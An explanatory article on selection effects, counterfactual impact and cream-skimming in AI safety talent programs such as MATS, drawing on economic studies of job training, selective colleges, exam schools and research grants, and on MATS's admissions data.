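# Selection effects and cream-skimming in AI safety talent programs

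## Why does a high placement rate not show that a program works?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It includes technical research on how AI systems behave, security work, and policy. The field is small, with a workforce of a few thousand people according to BlueDot Impact, one of the organisations that recruit for it. Some organisations exist mainly to enlarge the field, and they run fellowships, bootcamps and courses that bring people into AI safety work or prepare them for it. "Talent program" here means any of these.

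The programs differ a good deal in what they offer. MATS, a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London, runs a twelve-week research fellowship. Its winter 2027 fellows work under mentors from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and receive $6,400 a month, a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month, and free housing, meals and travel. LASR Labs, also in London, pays participants £15,000 for thirteen weeks of full-time work, in which teams of three or four each write a research paper. AI Safety Camp runs online on much less money, with teams that spend three months on projects chosen in advance. It told donors that $40,000 would pay for an edition with 25 projects. BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. According to its *About us* page, more than 10,000 people have taken its free online courses, which last 25 to 40 hours each.

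The fellowships turn away nearly everyone who applies. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers for the summer 2026 round, or 5.7%. Pivotal, a similar research fellowship, puts its own rate at about 3% and the range for programs of its kind at 1% to 5%. MATS puts applicants through several rounds of tests and a review by mentors, so the people it admits differ from the people it rejects before the fellowship begins.

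Programs usually advertise a placement rate, the share of their alumni who work in AI safety at a stated time. MATS reports that 75% of the alumni who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security. In an earlier call for applications, it reported 80% for those who had graduated before 2025. LASR Labs reports 90% for its previous cohorts. BlueDot Impact reports that 25% of graduates are in "impactful roles" within six months of a course, but gives no definition of the term with the figure. These rates don't show what the programs achieve, or which program achieves more, because they don't show how many of the alumni would have worked in AI safety anyway.

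### What would have happened anyway

A placement rate does not account for the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people without the program. The program's effect on the people it admits is the placement rate minus the baseline entry rate, which is the share of those people who would have entered AI safety work without the program.

A program with 100 alumni, 80 of whom work in the field, has a placement rate of 80%. If 65 of the 100 would have entered the field without the program, its effect is 15 percentage points. If only 20 would have, its effect is 60 points. The placement rate is the same in both cases, so measuring it more carefully cannot show which effect the program had.

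An 80% placement rate alone puts only very wide limits on a program's effect. The baseline, meaning the share of participants who would have entered the field anyway, could in principle be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so the effect could be anywhere from a gain of 80 percentage points to a loss of 20. A loss is possible because a program can take up months that a well-qualified person would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. A higher placement rate also doesn't imply a larger effect. A course with a 25% placement rate and a 5% baseline has an effect of 20 points, which is larger than the 15-point effect of a program with an 80% placement rate and a 65% baseline.

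Programs' descriptions of their participants hint at the baseline entry rate but don't give a number. Some suggest a fairly high rate, at least in some programs. LASR Labs describes itself as a good fit for applicants who want to join a technical AI safety team within the next year, and BlueDot Impact aims its in-person programs at people who have already decided to work on AI safety. Many of these people would presumably have kept trying to enter the field anyway. Other descriptions suggest a lower rate. MATS says it looks for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook, and LASR Labs has taken people with doctorates in chemistry or physics who had never worked directly on AI safety research.

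A program's baseline entry rate also depends on what other programs exist, because programs overlap. LASR Labs lists MATS, Pivotal and two others as similar to it. Someone who took part in one fellowship might otherwise have joined another and reached the same job. That person counts toward the first fellowship's baseline entry rate, even if they would never have entered the field had no fellowships existed. A single program can therefore have a small effect even when all the programs together have a large one.

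The program effect also depends on when it is measured. Someone who would have entered the field two years later without the program counts toward the effect one year after graduation, but not three years after. Getting someone into AI safety work sooner than they would have managed alone is called acceleration, and some programs say it is a large part of their purpose. MATS, for example, describes its fellows as people it has "accelerated". The program effect is also an average over everyone admitted, so it may differ from the effect on marginal applicants, whose application scores are close to the admission cutoff. A funder would want to know the effect on marginal applicants before paying for ten more places.

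### Comparing participants with other people

Nobody can observe how participants would have fared without the program, so the obvious substitute is to compare them with people who did not take part, such as rejected applicants. *The Experimental Ideal*, a draft textbook chapter by the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, sets out what this comparison yields.

Write D = 1 for a person who took part and D = 0 for a person who did not. Each person has two potential outcomes: Y₁ with the program and Y₀ without it. Let an outcome be 1 if the person works in AI safety at the chosen date and 0 if not, so that an average outcome, written E, is simply a share of people. An evaluator can observe Y₁ among participants and Y₀ among everyone else. The gap between those two averages splits as follows:

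E[Y₁ | D = 1] − E[Y₀ | D = 0] = (E[Y₁ | D = 1] − E[Y₀ | D = 1]) + (E[Y₀ | D = 1] − E[Y₀ | D = 0])

In words, participants' outcomes minus non-participants' outcomes equals the program effect plus the difference that would have existed anyway. The baseline entry rate, E[Y₀ | D = 1], is subtracted once and added once, so the equation holds whatever its value. Data on the left-hand side are therefore not enough to determine how the total divides between the two brackets on the right. Angrist and Pischke call the second bracket selection bias. The term also refers to the error of crediting the program with a difference that existed beforehand.

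Suppose that 80% of the alumni in the example work in the field, compared with 10% of rejected applicants. All of the following are consistent with this observed gap of 70 percentage points.

| Baseline entry rate of those admitted | Program effect | Selection bias | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 15 points | 55 points | 70 points |
| 40% | 40 points | 30 points | 70 points |
| 20% | 60 points | 10 points | 70 points |

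Selection bias can also make a program look worse than it is. Angrist and Pischke give the example of hospitals. In a 2005 American health survey, 7,774 people who had spent a night in hospital during the past year rated their health at 2.79 on average, on a scale where 1 is excellent and 5 is poor. The 90,049 who had not been in hospital averaged 2.07. The gap is more likely to arise because ill people go to hospital than because hospitals make people ill. This prior difference in health can be large enough to completely hide a real benefit from treatment. Selective fellowships probably have the opposite problem, since they admit people whose prospects were better from the start.

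A training program's estimated effect can depend heavily on the comparison used. *Vocational Training for Disadvantaged Youth*, a teaching case from the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab, uses data on a program that Colombia's government started in 2001. Among 910 women, 46.92% had a job before the program and 70.22% had one some months after it, a relative rise of nearly 50%. But the Colombian economy was growing over the same period. Comparing participants with women who had not taken part reduced the estimated gain to about 10%. Comparing the change in each group's employment, which removes any fixed advantage one group had at the start, reduced it to 5.85%, and a regression that adjusted for age, marriage, education and city gave 5.7%. A placement rate offered as proof of success is a before-and-after comparison, the crudest of these methods, that assumes nobody had a job before the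 program.

Rejected applicants are an imperfect comparison group for other reasons too. Some are accepted later; MATS says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times. Alumni may also displace others by taking jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled. The usual algebra assumes this does not happen. In *A Formal Model of a Performance Incentive System*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) explicitly assume that one person's outcome in their model of job training does not depend on who else takes part. That assumption is doubtful in a field with few openings. If an alumnus gets a post that would have gone to a rejected applicant, the alumni gain one placement and the rejected group loses one, so the observed gap widens although the field has not grown.

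### Three problems that often run together

Critics of talent programs tend to use "selection effects" for several different problems. Cream-skimming, or admitting people who would probably have succeeded anyway, reduces the program's actual effect. Selection bias distorts the estimate of that effect without changing the effect itself. Missing data on alumni makes the placement rate itself inaccurate.

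Cream-skimming means admitting the applicants most likely to succeed anyway, instead of those who would gain most from the program. In the earlier example, 100 alumni had a placement rate of 80% and a baseline of 65%. If the program had instead admitted 100 other applicants, of whom 10 would have entered the field without the program and 50 with it, its placement rate would have been 50% rather than 80%, but its effect would have been 40 points rather than 15. A program that chose between the two groups by expected placement rate would pick the first, and the field would have 25 fewer people than if it had picked the second.

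Heckman and colleagues trace this temptation to the way funders measure performance. The American job-training centers they study had to meet standards for their trainees' results soon after training. Every such system the economists know of measures short-term outcome levels rather than the long-run difference that training made. AI safety programs have no official standards of that kind, but a donor who compares placement rates could create a similar incentive.

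Picking strong applicants is not necessarily a mistake. In the model of Heckman and colleagues, a person's gain from training can depend on how well they would have done without it, so the strongest applicants might also benefit most from a good mentor. If the outcome is whether someone enters the field, strong applicants have little room to gain, since a person with a 90% chance of entering anyway can gain at most ten percentage points. They have more room to gain if the outcome is the quality of their research, which has no such ceiling.

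Selection bias, by contrast, is a fault in the evaluation, and it can be large even when a program does a great deal of good. In the middle row of the table, the admitted people had a head start of 30 points over the rejected ones, yet the program still doubled the number who entered the field, from 40 to 80. Proof that the admitted group was far stronger to begin with would establish the 30-point head start, but not whether the program added the other 40 points.

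Cream-skimming can also occur without selection bias. A program could shortlist its 200 strongest applicants, nearly all of whom would enter the field anyway, and then admit 100 of them by lottery. The lottery makes the two groups alike on average, so comparing the 100 who were admitted with the 100 who were not would give an unbiased estimate of the program's effect on entry into the field, and that estimate would be close to zero.

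A placement rate can also mislead because of who is missing from the count. Survivorship bias is the error of counting only the people who stayed or succeeded. If ten more people had started alongside the 100 alumni, dropped out, and never entered the field, the share of starters in AI safety work would be 80 of 110, or about 73%. Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. MATS acknowledges this risk in its analysis of a 2025 alumni survey with 123 respondents. It describes the sample as heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni, and advises reading the results as an upper bound on the program's impact.

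Suppose that 60 of the 100 alumni answer a survey and 54 of them work in the field, so the program reports a placement rate of 90%. If 26 of the 40 who did not answer also work in the field, the true rate is 80%. Even an evaluator who knew that 65 of the 100 would have entered the field without the program would estimate the program's effect at 25 percentage points, when it is 15.

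## What happened when other selective programs were tested for cream-skimming?

Cream-skimming became a public controversy in the United States in the 1980s, after the federal government began rewarding job-training centers for the share of their trainees who found work. Economists have since studied the closely related question of how much of the success of people chosen for selective schools, selective colleges and research grants would have happened anyway.

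### Job-training centers that earned money for placements

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982 created what was for years the largest federal training program. More than 600 local centers offered low-income people classroom courses, subsidized on-the-job training and help with job searches. Congress funded training for only a small fraction of those eligible, so the centers had to choose whom to serve. The law required them to serve "those who can benefit from, and are most in need of" training, but gave no rule for cases where these were different people.

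The reward system described in *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) favoured people who were likely to find a job, whether or not they were needy or stood to benefit. The federal government set targets for trainees' employment, either when they left the program or 13 weeks later, and for the wages of those who had found work. A successful center could receive as much as 20 to 30% on top of its regular budget. It could not pay the award to its staff as bonuses, but could spend the money more freely than its other funds. States could adjust the targets for local economic conditions and for the kinds of people a center served, which should have weakened the incentive somewhat. Even so, a trainee who would have found the same job without training counted as much toward the target as one who got the job because of the training.

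Officials treated JTPA's placement rate as proof of success. *Reality or Illusion* (Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond, 1992) quotes Elizabeth Dole, then Secretary of Labor, calling JTPA "the most successful training program undertaken" and noting that 68% of those who finished it got jobs. Critics replied that JTPA centers had achieved this by picking the people easiest to place.

In the published version of their study, *The Effect of Creaming on Placement Rates*, Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond (1993) compared trainees in Tennessee with the state's eligible population, identified from a large government household survey. They estimated how personal characteristics affected both the chance of getting into the program and the chance of finding a job after it. They then calculated that the placement rate would have fallen from 71% to about 62% if the centers had drawn trainees at random from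 everyone eligible. The centers did skim, mainly by passing over people with poor education or poor health, but Anderson and colleagues concluded that they skimmed less than some critics had suggested.

The centers also did not simply maximise their placement rates. In the 1992 version, Anderson and colleagues found that women were fairly represented among trainees and mothers on welfare were somewhat overrepresented, although both groups were less likely to find work afterwards. City residents made up 62% of the eligible population but only 24% of trainees. Their underrepresentation explained over a third of the gap between the actual and simulated placement rates, and it resulted more from how the state distributed places across districts than from whom any one center chose.

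Anderson and colleagues isolated how much selection raised the advertised placement rate. The remaining 62% is still a placement rate, so it does not measure the program's effect.

Their comparison also mixes the choices of staff with the choices of applicants, since many eligible people never apply. Heckman and colleagues describe an earlier study, by Heckman and Smith, that examined each step toward enrollment separately. Many of the least educated people had never heard of JTPA, which caseworkers did little to cause. But among applicants whom the centers had already accepted, those who were black, poor, without a high-school education or without recent work were less likely to end up enrolled. Staff had the most influence at this last step, so the pattern suggests some cream-skimming, although some of these people may have withdrawn by choice.

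*What Do Bureaucrats Do?* (Heckman, Smith and Taber, 1996) examined caseworkers' own decisions and found the opposite. It used records of everyone who had applied to one center, in Corpus Christi, Texas, over two years. The caseworkers there preferred the least employable applicants, seemingly because they wanted to help the neediest people, even if that made the center's results somewhat worse. The economists suggest that the performance standards may have counteracted this preference. They found only weak evidence that the caseworkers chose the people who would gain most.

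Corpus Christi was one of more than 600 centers, and others behaved differently. At the center in Cook County, Illinois, Carolyn Heinrich found that managers wrote placement targets into their contracts with training providers, and that a provider's past cost per placement was the most important factor in winning new contracts. A reward for placements therefore gives staff a reason to skim, but whether they do depends on what else they care about and how closely managers hold them to the target.

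### A likely success and a likely gain

A placement target rewards a center for choosing people with a high Y₁, their outcome with the program. A center that wanted to do the most good would choose people with a large Y₁ − Y₀, the difference between their outcomes with and without the program. Knowing one of these quantities may not help predict the other.

Suppose a course raised everyone's annual earnings by $1,000. Some trainees would still earn far more than others, and a good selection test might accurately predict which ones. But the test couldn't identify who gained most, because everyone gained the same amount, so cream-skimming would neither increase nor reduce the total gain. Only data on gains can show whether strong applicants to a given program benefit more than weak ones, less, or equally.

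The government ran a randomised experiment on JTPA that provided such data. At 16 centers, researchers randomly assigned accepted applicants either to the program or to a control group that could not use its services for 18 months. Heckman and colleagues divided the adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, race, education and employment status. For each group, they estimated the program's effect on earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months. They then checked whether the groups that did best on the short-term measures used to set the centers' awards had also gained the most from the program.

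Short-term outcomes did not reliably predict how much groups gained from training. Among women, 15 of the 16 estimated relationships between the two were negative, so the groups that looked more successful soon after training had, if anything, gained less from it. Among men, 5 of the 16 were negative. Only one of the 32 relationships was statistically significant at the 5% level, and it was negative. Groups of women with higher wages on leaving the program had smaller gains in employment. That relationship was also the closest fit, and it explained just 12% of the variation in gains between groups. Heckman and colleagues describe the link between short-term outcomes and long-term impacts as "essentially a zero correlation".

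Being on welfare predicts worse outcomes, yet women on welfare gained an estimated $3,624 in earnings over 30 months, while other women lost an estimated $947. Among men, those who already had a job when they entered the experiment gained an estimated $2,839 over 18 months, while those outside the labour force lost an estimated $2,194. On these estimates, favouring applicants with good prospects would have been a mistake among the women but the right policy among the men. The exact amounts deserve little weight, because these are among the few clear contrasts in a long list of comparisons, most of which were too imprecise to show any difference.

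Cream-skimming probably made little difference to how much good JTPA did. Heckman and colleagues compared the distribution of earnings in the treated and control groups, assuming that training did not change how people ranked by earnings. Women in the bottom fifth gained nothing, because they had no earnings with or without the program. Between the 20th and 90th percentiles, the gains were modest and roughly equal. A center that favoured stronger applicants within this range would have reduced its total earnings gains only slightly, while serving only the bottom fifth would have reduced them considerably. The economists conclude that the case against cream-skimming in JTPA must be based on fairness to the neediest people.

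Short-term results can mislead partly because a good course may lead people into further study. They earn less at first and more later, so the training looks worst while its benefits are building up. Heckman and colleagues found five other studies that compared short-term measures with long-term gains, and most were also discouraging. The most favourable study looked at a program that trained welfare recipients only for home health care, which gave them little reason to study further.

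Staff judgement has not proved a reliable substitute. Bell and Orr, whose work Heckman and colleagues cite, found that caseworkers in the home health program were poor at predicting who would gain. *What is the Value Added by Caseworkers?* reports that Swiss caseworkers were not very good at matching unemployed people to the services that would most improve their chances of work. They may have lacked the skill, or they may have had another aim, such as giving the most expensive help to those worst off. Similarly, a research fellowship's admissions process could be excellent at spotting future researchers without identifying which of them need the fellowship.

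### Colleges that admit the most promising students

JTPA's trainees were all disadvantaged, so even the strongest of them had faced serious obstacles. Selective colleges resemble AI safety fellowships more closely, because they turn away many good applicants and their graduates would probably have done well elsewhere.

Colleges are difficult to study because admissions officers see things that researchers usually do not, such as essays, interviews and letters of recommendation. Dale and Krueger (2002), in *Estimating the Payoff to Attending a More Selective College*, used the officers' judgement without seeing the files. They compared students who had applied to similar colleges and received the same acceptances and rejections, but had then chosen differently. One student might have turned down the University of Pennsylvania for Pennsylvania State University, while another with the same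 offers did the reverse. Two students whom several admissions committees had judged alike probably had similar unobserved strengths.

The data covered people who entered 30 mostly very selective colleges in 1976 and were working full time in 1995. Dale and Krueger measured a college's selectivity by its students' average score on the SAT, the standard American admissions test. The table shows the estimated difference in earnings associated with attending a college whose average score was 100 points higher.

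| How Dale and Krueger compared students | Number of students | Difference in earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for each student's own SAT score, school rank and background | 14,238 | +7.6% |
| Same decisions from similarly selective colleges | 6,335 | −1.6% |
| Same decisions from exactly the same colleges | 2,330 | about −10% |
| Adjusting for the average SAT score of the colleges a student applied to | 14,238 | −0.1% |

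When Dale and Krueger adjusted for test scores and family background, as most earlier researchers had done, an apparent benefit of 7.6% remained. The benefit vanished once they compared students with the same admissions results. The estimate of −1.6% is statistically indistinguishable from zero and precise enough to rule out a benefit of more than about 3%. The 10% loss comes from the smallest sample and is hard to believe as an effect of good colleges, but it gives no sign that looser matching had hidden a benefit.

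Students' later earnings were also linked to the colleges that had rejected them. Among those with at least one rejection, students rejected by colleges with average scores 100 points higher earned about 7% more. These colleges never taught the students they rejected, so the link must reflect the applicants' ambition or ability.

The method depends on students choosing among their offers for reasons unrelated to how much they would later earn. Students with higher SAT scores were slightly more likely to take the most selective offer, which would tend to exaggerate the benefit of selective colleges. This makes the null result more convincing. But students may choose the college that suits them. Dale and Krueger give the example of a future engineer, who would do at least as well at Penn State as at Williams College, which has no engineering major. If the students who turn down selective colleges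 have the least to gain from them, the average student might still gain something.

The null result had one important exception. Attending a college with an average score 200 points higher raised earnings by about 8% for students from families in the bottom tenth by predicted income, compared with almost nothing for those from families with average income. Dale and Krueger (2011), in *Estimating the Return to College Selectivity over the Career*, repeated the analysis with government earnings records and added students who had started college in 1989. The overall return was again generally indistinguishable from zero, but it remained large for black and Hispanic students and for those whose parents had less education. The applicants who gained may well have been those with fewer other routes to a good career.

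### Elite colleges and their waitlists

*Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2023), a later study of an even more selective group of colleges, found large effects, though not on average earnings. It examined the "Ivy-Plus" colleges, which are the eight members of the Ivy League plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford, using admissions records from several of them linked to tax data.

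Chetty and colleagues focused on applicants whom colleges had waitlisted, about 10% of the total. The colleges eventually admitted 3.3% of these, often to fill a gap in the class, such as a missing player in the orchestra. The researchers compared those who were admitted from the waitlist with those who were not.

Chetty and colleagues checked whether applicants admitted from the waitlist were simply better candidates by looking at how other Ivy-Plus colleges had judged them. Applicants accepted outright by one college had about a 50% chance of getting into another, while those rejected outright had less than a 10% chance, so the colleges evidently valued similar things. But waitlisted applicants who got in were no more likely to be admitted elsewhere than those who didn't. The two waitlisted groups also had nearly identical predicted outcomes based on their test scores, backgrounds and ratings.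 Those admitted were more likely to have rich parents or parents who had attended the college, but the results were very similar when Chetty and colleagues left such students out.

Admission from the waitlist had a small effect on average income but markedly raised the chance of exceptional success. In the 2023 draft, attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of an average highly selective state university raised a student's predicted chance of reaching the top 1% of earners from 10.4% to 15.0%. It raised the chance of attending an elite graduate school from 6.2% to 11.7%, and the chance of working at a prestigious firm from 8.0% to 24.5%. In the published version, Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2026) put the increase in the chance of reaching the top 1% at 50%.

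The income figures are partly forecasts. Most of the students were too young to have reached their peak earnings, so Chetty and colleagues estimated their chances of reaching the top 1% from the employer or graduate school they had joined by age 25. Among the smaller group who could be followed to age 33, students admitted from the waitlist were about 5 percentage points more likely to be in the top 1%, but the margin of error was wide.

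These results conflict less with Dale and Krueger's than they may appear to. Chetty and colleagues also applied the older method, comparing students with the same offers, to their own data. They too found very little effect on average earnings, but they also found an increase of about 4 percentage points in the chance of reaching the top 1%. Dale and Krueger had estimated only average effects. An evaluation of a research fellowship could miss a similar effect if it counted how many alumni had jobs in the field but ignored whether a few had done outstanding work.

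The benefit also depended heavily on where a student would have gone otherwise. Students whose alternatives were about as good as an Ivy-Plus college gained very little from admission, while those who would have attended an average state flagship got the full benefit. The overlap between AI safety fellowships should reduce each program's effect in the same way.

### Schools with an entrance exam

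Exam schools are competitive public secondary schools that select their pupils by a test. Abdulkadiroglu, Angrist and Pathak (2014), in *The Elite Illusion*, studied three in Boston and three in New York using a regression discontinuity design. Each school ranks applicants by score and admits them down to a cutoff. Pupils just above the cutoff are almost the same as pupils just below it, so a jump in later achievement at the cutoff would be caused by the school.

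The researchers found little improvement in achievement, even for the ablest applicants near a cutoff. There were modest exceptions. In Boston, an exam school seemed to raise minority pupils' English scores somewhat, and a small group who applied for ninth-grade entry appeared to do better on the SAT. Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues concluded that better learning for a broad set of pupils could not justify the intense competition for places. So these schools' high scores must owe a great deal to the scores their pupils arrived with. But achievement tests are a narrow measure, and the waitlist study suggests that a selective institution can change careers in ways that an average score would miss.

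### Research grants for young scientists

*The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) examined Dutch grants for researchers who had recently completed their doctorates. Expert reviewers scored each proposal, and the funder supported those above a threshold. Over the next eight years, applicants who scored just above the threshold accumulated more than twice as much research funding as those who scored just below it.

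Winning the first grant appeared to be an advantage in itself. The researchers found no evidence that achievements made possible by that grant explained the winners' later success. Part of the gap between winners and losers also arose because people who had narrowly missed a grant applied for further grants less often.

Of these programs, the early-career grant most resembles a mentored research fellowship. In both, experts choose among promising people near the start of a research career, the winners receive support for a limited period, and the outcome of interest is what they do next. JTPA is a closer parallel for the pressure to report placements, but it served a very different population, and a college education lasts years longer than a fellowship. However, the grant provides money without a mentor and goes to people who already hold doctorates, whereas a fellowship may introduce someone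 to the field. The Dutch results therefore bear mainly on a fellowship's value as a credential, and much less on what fellows learn from their mentors.

Rejection discouraged the unsuccessful Dutch applicants, and this affects how to interpret such a comparison. If rejected applicants give up, the gap between those who were just admitted and those who just missed includes the harm done by rejection. The gap would then overstate what the program adds compared with a world without it, where nobody would have been rejected. A similar study of AI safety fellowships, which some evaluators have proposed, would need to record whether rejected applicants kept trying.

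## What do AI safety programs reward when they admit people?

A program will have a high baseline entry rate if it admits people for traits that would have led them into AI safety work anyway. Records from MATS show in unusual detail how one fellowship chooses its participants.

Most of these records come from an unsigned analysis dated 10 May 2026, which MATS (2026) apparently prepared for internal planning of its autumn round. It consists of 31 short studies of applicants, mentors' ratings and alumni from several cohorts. Some of the written takeaways contradict the tables beside them, and the tables are safer to rely on.

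### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

*Summer 2026*, MATS's official page for the cohort, describes it as the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Applicants went through three stages. In the first, they described their background and motivation and chose one or more research tracks, such as theory or technical governance. A large language model then screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. MATS reports that 1,991 people, or 90%, passed.

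The second stage removed nearly 1,200 people, more than either of the other stages. A language model scored each applicant's materials against rubrics. In the empirical track, which covers experimental research and attracted 1,683 of the applicants, MATS combined these scores into a composite. MATS advanced roughly the top 600 people by composite score and others by different routes, so 804 reached the third stage.

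MATS mentors made the final choice. People applied to particular streams, each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda, and the mentors ranked the applicants they wanted. Between them, the streams ranked 189 applicants. MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

MATS weighted research skills at 50% of the composite, technical execution at 35% and soft skills at 15%. Technical execution was 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. MATS multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to their chosen streams, by 0.85 if it was adjacent, and by 0.6 if it was distant. On the composite's scale of 0 to 4, an applicant with a 3 on every component would have scored 3.0 if their experience was directly relevant and 2.4 if it was distant.

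MATS set these weights by judgement. Its *Are the composite weights right?* compares them with the weights that would have best predicted which applicants mentors ranked.

| Component | Weight in the composite | Weight that best fitted mentors' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills, adjusted for relevance | 50% | 57% |
| Machine learning engineering | 17.5% | 0% |
| Software engineering | 10.5% | 15% |
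| Mathematics | 7% | 23% |
| Soft skills | 15% | 5% |

The right-hand column is based on 480 people, of whom mentors ranked only 65. Machine learning engineering had a slightly negative coefficient, which MATS set to zero. The technical skills overlap, so the regression may have attributed their shared value to the other components, and the negative coefficient doesn't show that mentors dislike good engineers. The fitted weights predicted mentors' choices only a little better than the chosen weights did.

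MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 28.7% of empirical-track applicants in the top fifth of composite scores and 0.9% of those in the bottom fifth. Much of this gap arose because low scorers rarely got as far as a mentor. The composite predicted rankings less well among applicants who reached the third stage, where its AUC was 0.68, than across the whole track, where it was 0.82. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one, so a useless score has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

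The mentors also wanted different things. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that mentors in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, favoured mathematics and research skills, while those working on how to control and oversee AI systems favoured software engineering and soft skills. MATS describes its structure as a "chain of trust", in which advisors select mentors and mentors select fellows. A mentor choosing a collaborator for twelve weeks has good reason to pick whoever will do the best work, and little reason to consider whether that person would have managed without the fellowship.

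None of the composite's five components measures commitment to AI safety. Evidence of commitment came from other parts of the application and from what mentors learned themselves.

### Signs of prior commitment

Three signs of existing involvement in AI safety went with a much better chance of selection.

| Applicants to the summer 2026 round | Number of applicants | Share that mentors ranked |
|---|---|---|
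| Lowest fifth on agreement with a reference ordering of AI risks | 449 | 3.8% |
| Highest fifth on agreement with that ordering | 423 | 15.1% |
| No referee from an AI safety organization | 1,953 | 7.2% |
| At least one referee from an AI safety organization | 250 | 19.6% |
| First-time applicants | 1,633 | 6.2% |
| Returning applicants | 567 | 15.2% |

Applicants ranked a list of AI risks on the application form, and MATS scored their answers from 0 to 100 for agreement with its own reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* presents the score as one way to tell whether people are working on AI safety "for the right reasons". The score may equally reflect how much they have read, since anyone who follows the field's debates can guess the expected answer. Either explanation suggests that high scorers are more likely than other applicants to enter the field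 without the program's help, because they already share the field's priorities or know its literature.

In the table, this score's AUC declines only modestly, from 0.65 among all applicants to 0.61 among those in the empirical track who reached the third stage. Mentors therefore seem to have favoured people who agreed with the reference ordering, or some other quality that those people tended to have. The written takeaways, however, suggest that the score mattered little once applicants reached that stage.

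The figures on referees overstate the advantage of having one from an AI safety organization, because applicants whom MATS rejected early often had no references on file. Mentors ranked only 3 of the 412 applicants with none. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* gives enough detail to exclude this group. Among applicants with at least one reference, mentors ranked 19.6% of those with a referee from an AI safety organization and 8.9% of the rest, which is still a large difference.

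Such a referee would probably also help someone get a job without the fellowship. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. The interviewees trusted direct experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a respected colleague, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to generic academic recommendations. This is a good reason to expect that the 49 ranked applicants with a referee from the field already had good job prospects. The other 140, about three-quarters, had no such referee. A fellowship could give them an endorsement they would have struggled to get elsewhere, which would be a real effect of the program.

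Returning applicants made up about 26% of the pool but 46% of those whom mentors ranked. Their advantage persisted at the third stage, where in the empirical track mentors ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-time applicants. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* suggests that returning applicants may have learned more about AI safety since their first attempt, or just how to write a better application. It also suggests that people whose prospects have not improved may be less likely to try again.

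Reapplying suggests persistence, and persistent people are more likely to find a way into the field, which points to a high baseline for returning applicants. But someone who had found a good AI safety job after being turned down would have had less reason to reapply, so returning applicants may include many people who had already tried to enter the field without MATS and had not yet succeeded. That points to a lower baseline, at least over the following year or so.

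MATS asked applicants which kinds of AI safety activity they had taken part in, such as courses or research programs. The number they selected was barely better than chance as a predictor (AUC 0.525). The length of time they had been involved was somewhat better (0.597), although only 1,235 people gave a usable answer. MATS's explanation is that the count cannot distinguish someone with one substantial involvement from someone with several superficial ones. A fault in the form made the details of particular courses and programs unreliable, so MATS could not test whether some mattered more than others.

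Christopher Clay's data on nine fellowships, including MATS, also suggest that fellows do not need a long record in the field. Of the 647 participants and alumni in his dataset, 80 (12.4%) had already done another AI safety fellowship. At MATS, the share was 15.1%. Clay inferred that fellowships mostly recruit people from outside the usual sequence of such programs. That is probably right, but it does not show that these fellows were new to AI safety or undecided about it. Fellowships reject nearly all applicants, so most committed people will never have had the chance to do one. People can also become committed through reading, a student group or their own research.

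Clay also found that 72 people, or 11.1%, did another fellowship afterwards. At ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, the figure was 20.2%. If these people later found work in AI safety, each fellowship they did could count them in its placement rate.

The MATS figures also make it possible to work out how much favouring a particular trait could raise the baseline. Let s be the share of applicants with the trait and s′ the share of ranked applicants with it. Let b₁ and b₀ be the baseline entry rates of people with and without the trait. If mentors pick typical members of each group, their preference for the trait raises the baseline of the ranked group, relative to all applicants, by:

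(s′ − s) × (b₁ − b₀)

For returning applicants, s′ − s is about 20 percentage points. If 60% of returning applicants and 40% of first-time applicants would have entered the field anyway, the mentors' preference raised the baseline by only about 4 points. The largest possible increase is about 20 points, which would require that every returning applicant and no first-time applicant would have entered anyway. Applications with a referee from an AI safety organization make up 11% of all applications and 26% of ranked ones, so the maximum increase from preferring them is about 15 points.

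The entry rates in this example are invented, because MATS's analysis does not cover rejected applicants' later careers. Mentors also select on several traits at once, including some missing from the data, so the total effect of selection could be larger. Still, neither of these two preferences alone could explain a very high baseline. If MATS's baseline is very high, that is probably partly because of who applies.

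### Why programs want committed people

MATS has tried to attract applicants who already care about AI safety. In a 2023 post, MATS said it advertised mainly by word of mouth, on AI safety chat groups and job boards, and on two online forums popular with people in the field. Most of its fellows came from the AI safety community or from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good.

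The post replied to critics who feared that programs like MATS would train people who then advanced AI capabilities, meaning the power of AI systems as opposed to their safety. Fellows learn to run experiments on advanced models, a skill AI companies pay well for. If a fellow later helps a company build more powerful systems, the program may have increased the danger it exists to reduce. Critics also worried that rapid growth would bring in people who were naive or too ready to defer to others, and that there would be too few jobs for everyone.

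MATS answered partly by pointing to barriers that would put off people without a real interest in safety. It paid much less than a typical fellow could earn as an intern in industry. Applicants had to answer difficult questions about AI safety, and fellows needed background knowledge equivalent to an introductory course. MATS similarly tells current applicants that, because its only goal is to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, it wants people who are "genuinely committed" to the cause and are not just looking for a career in AI.

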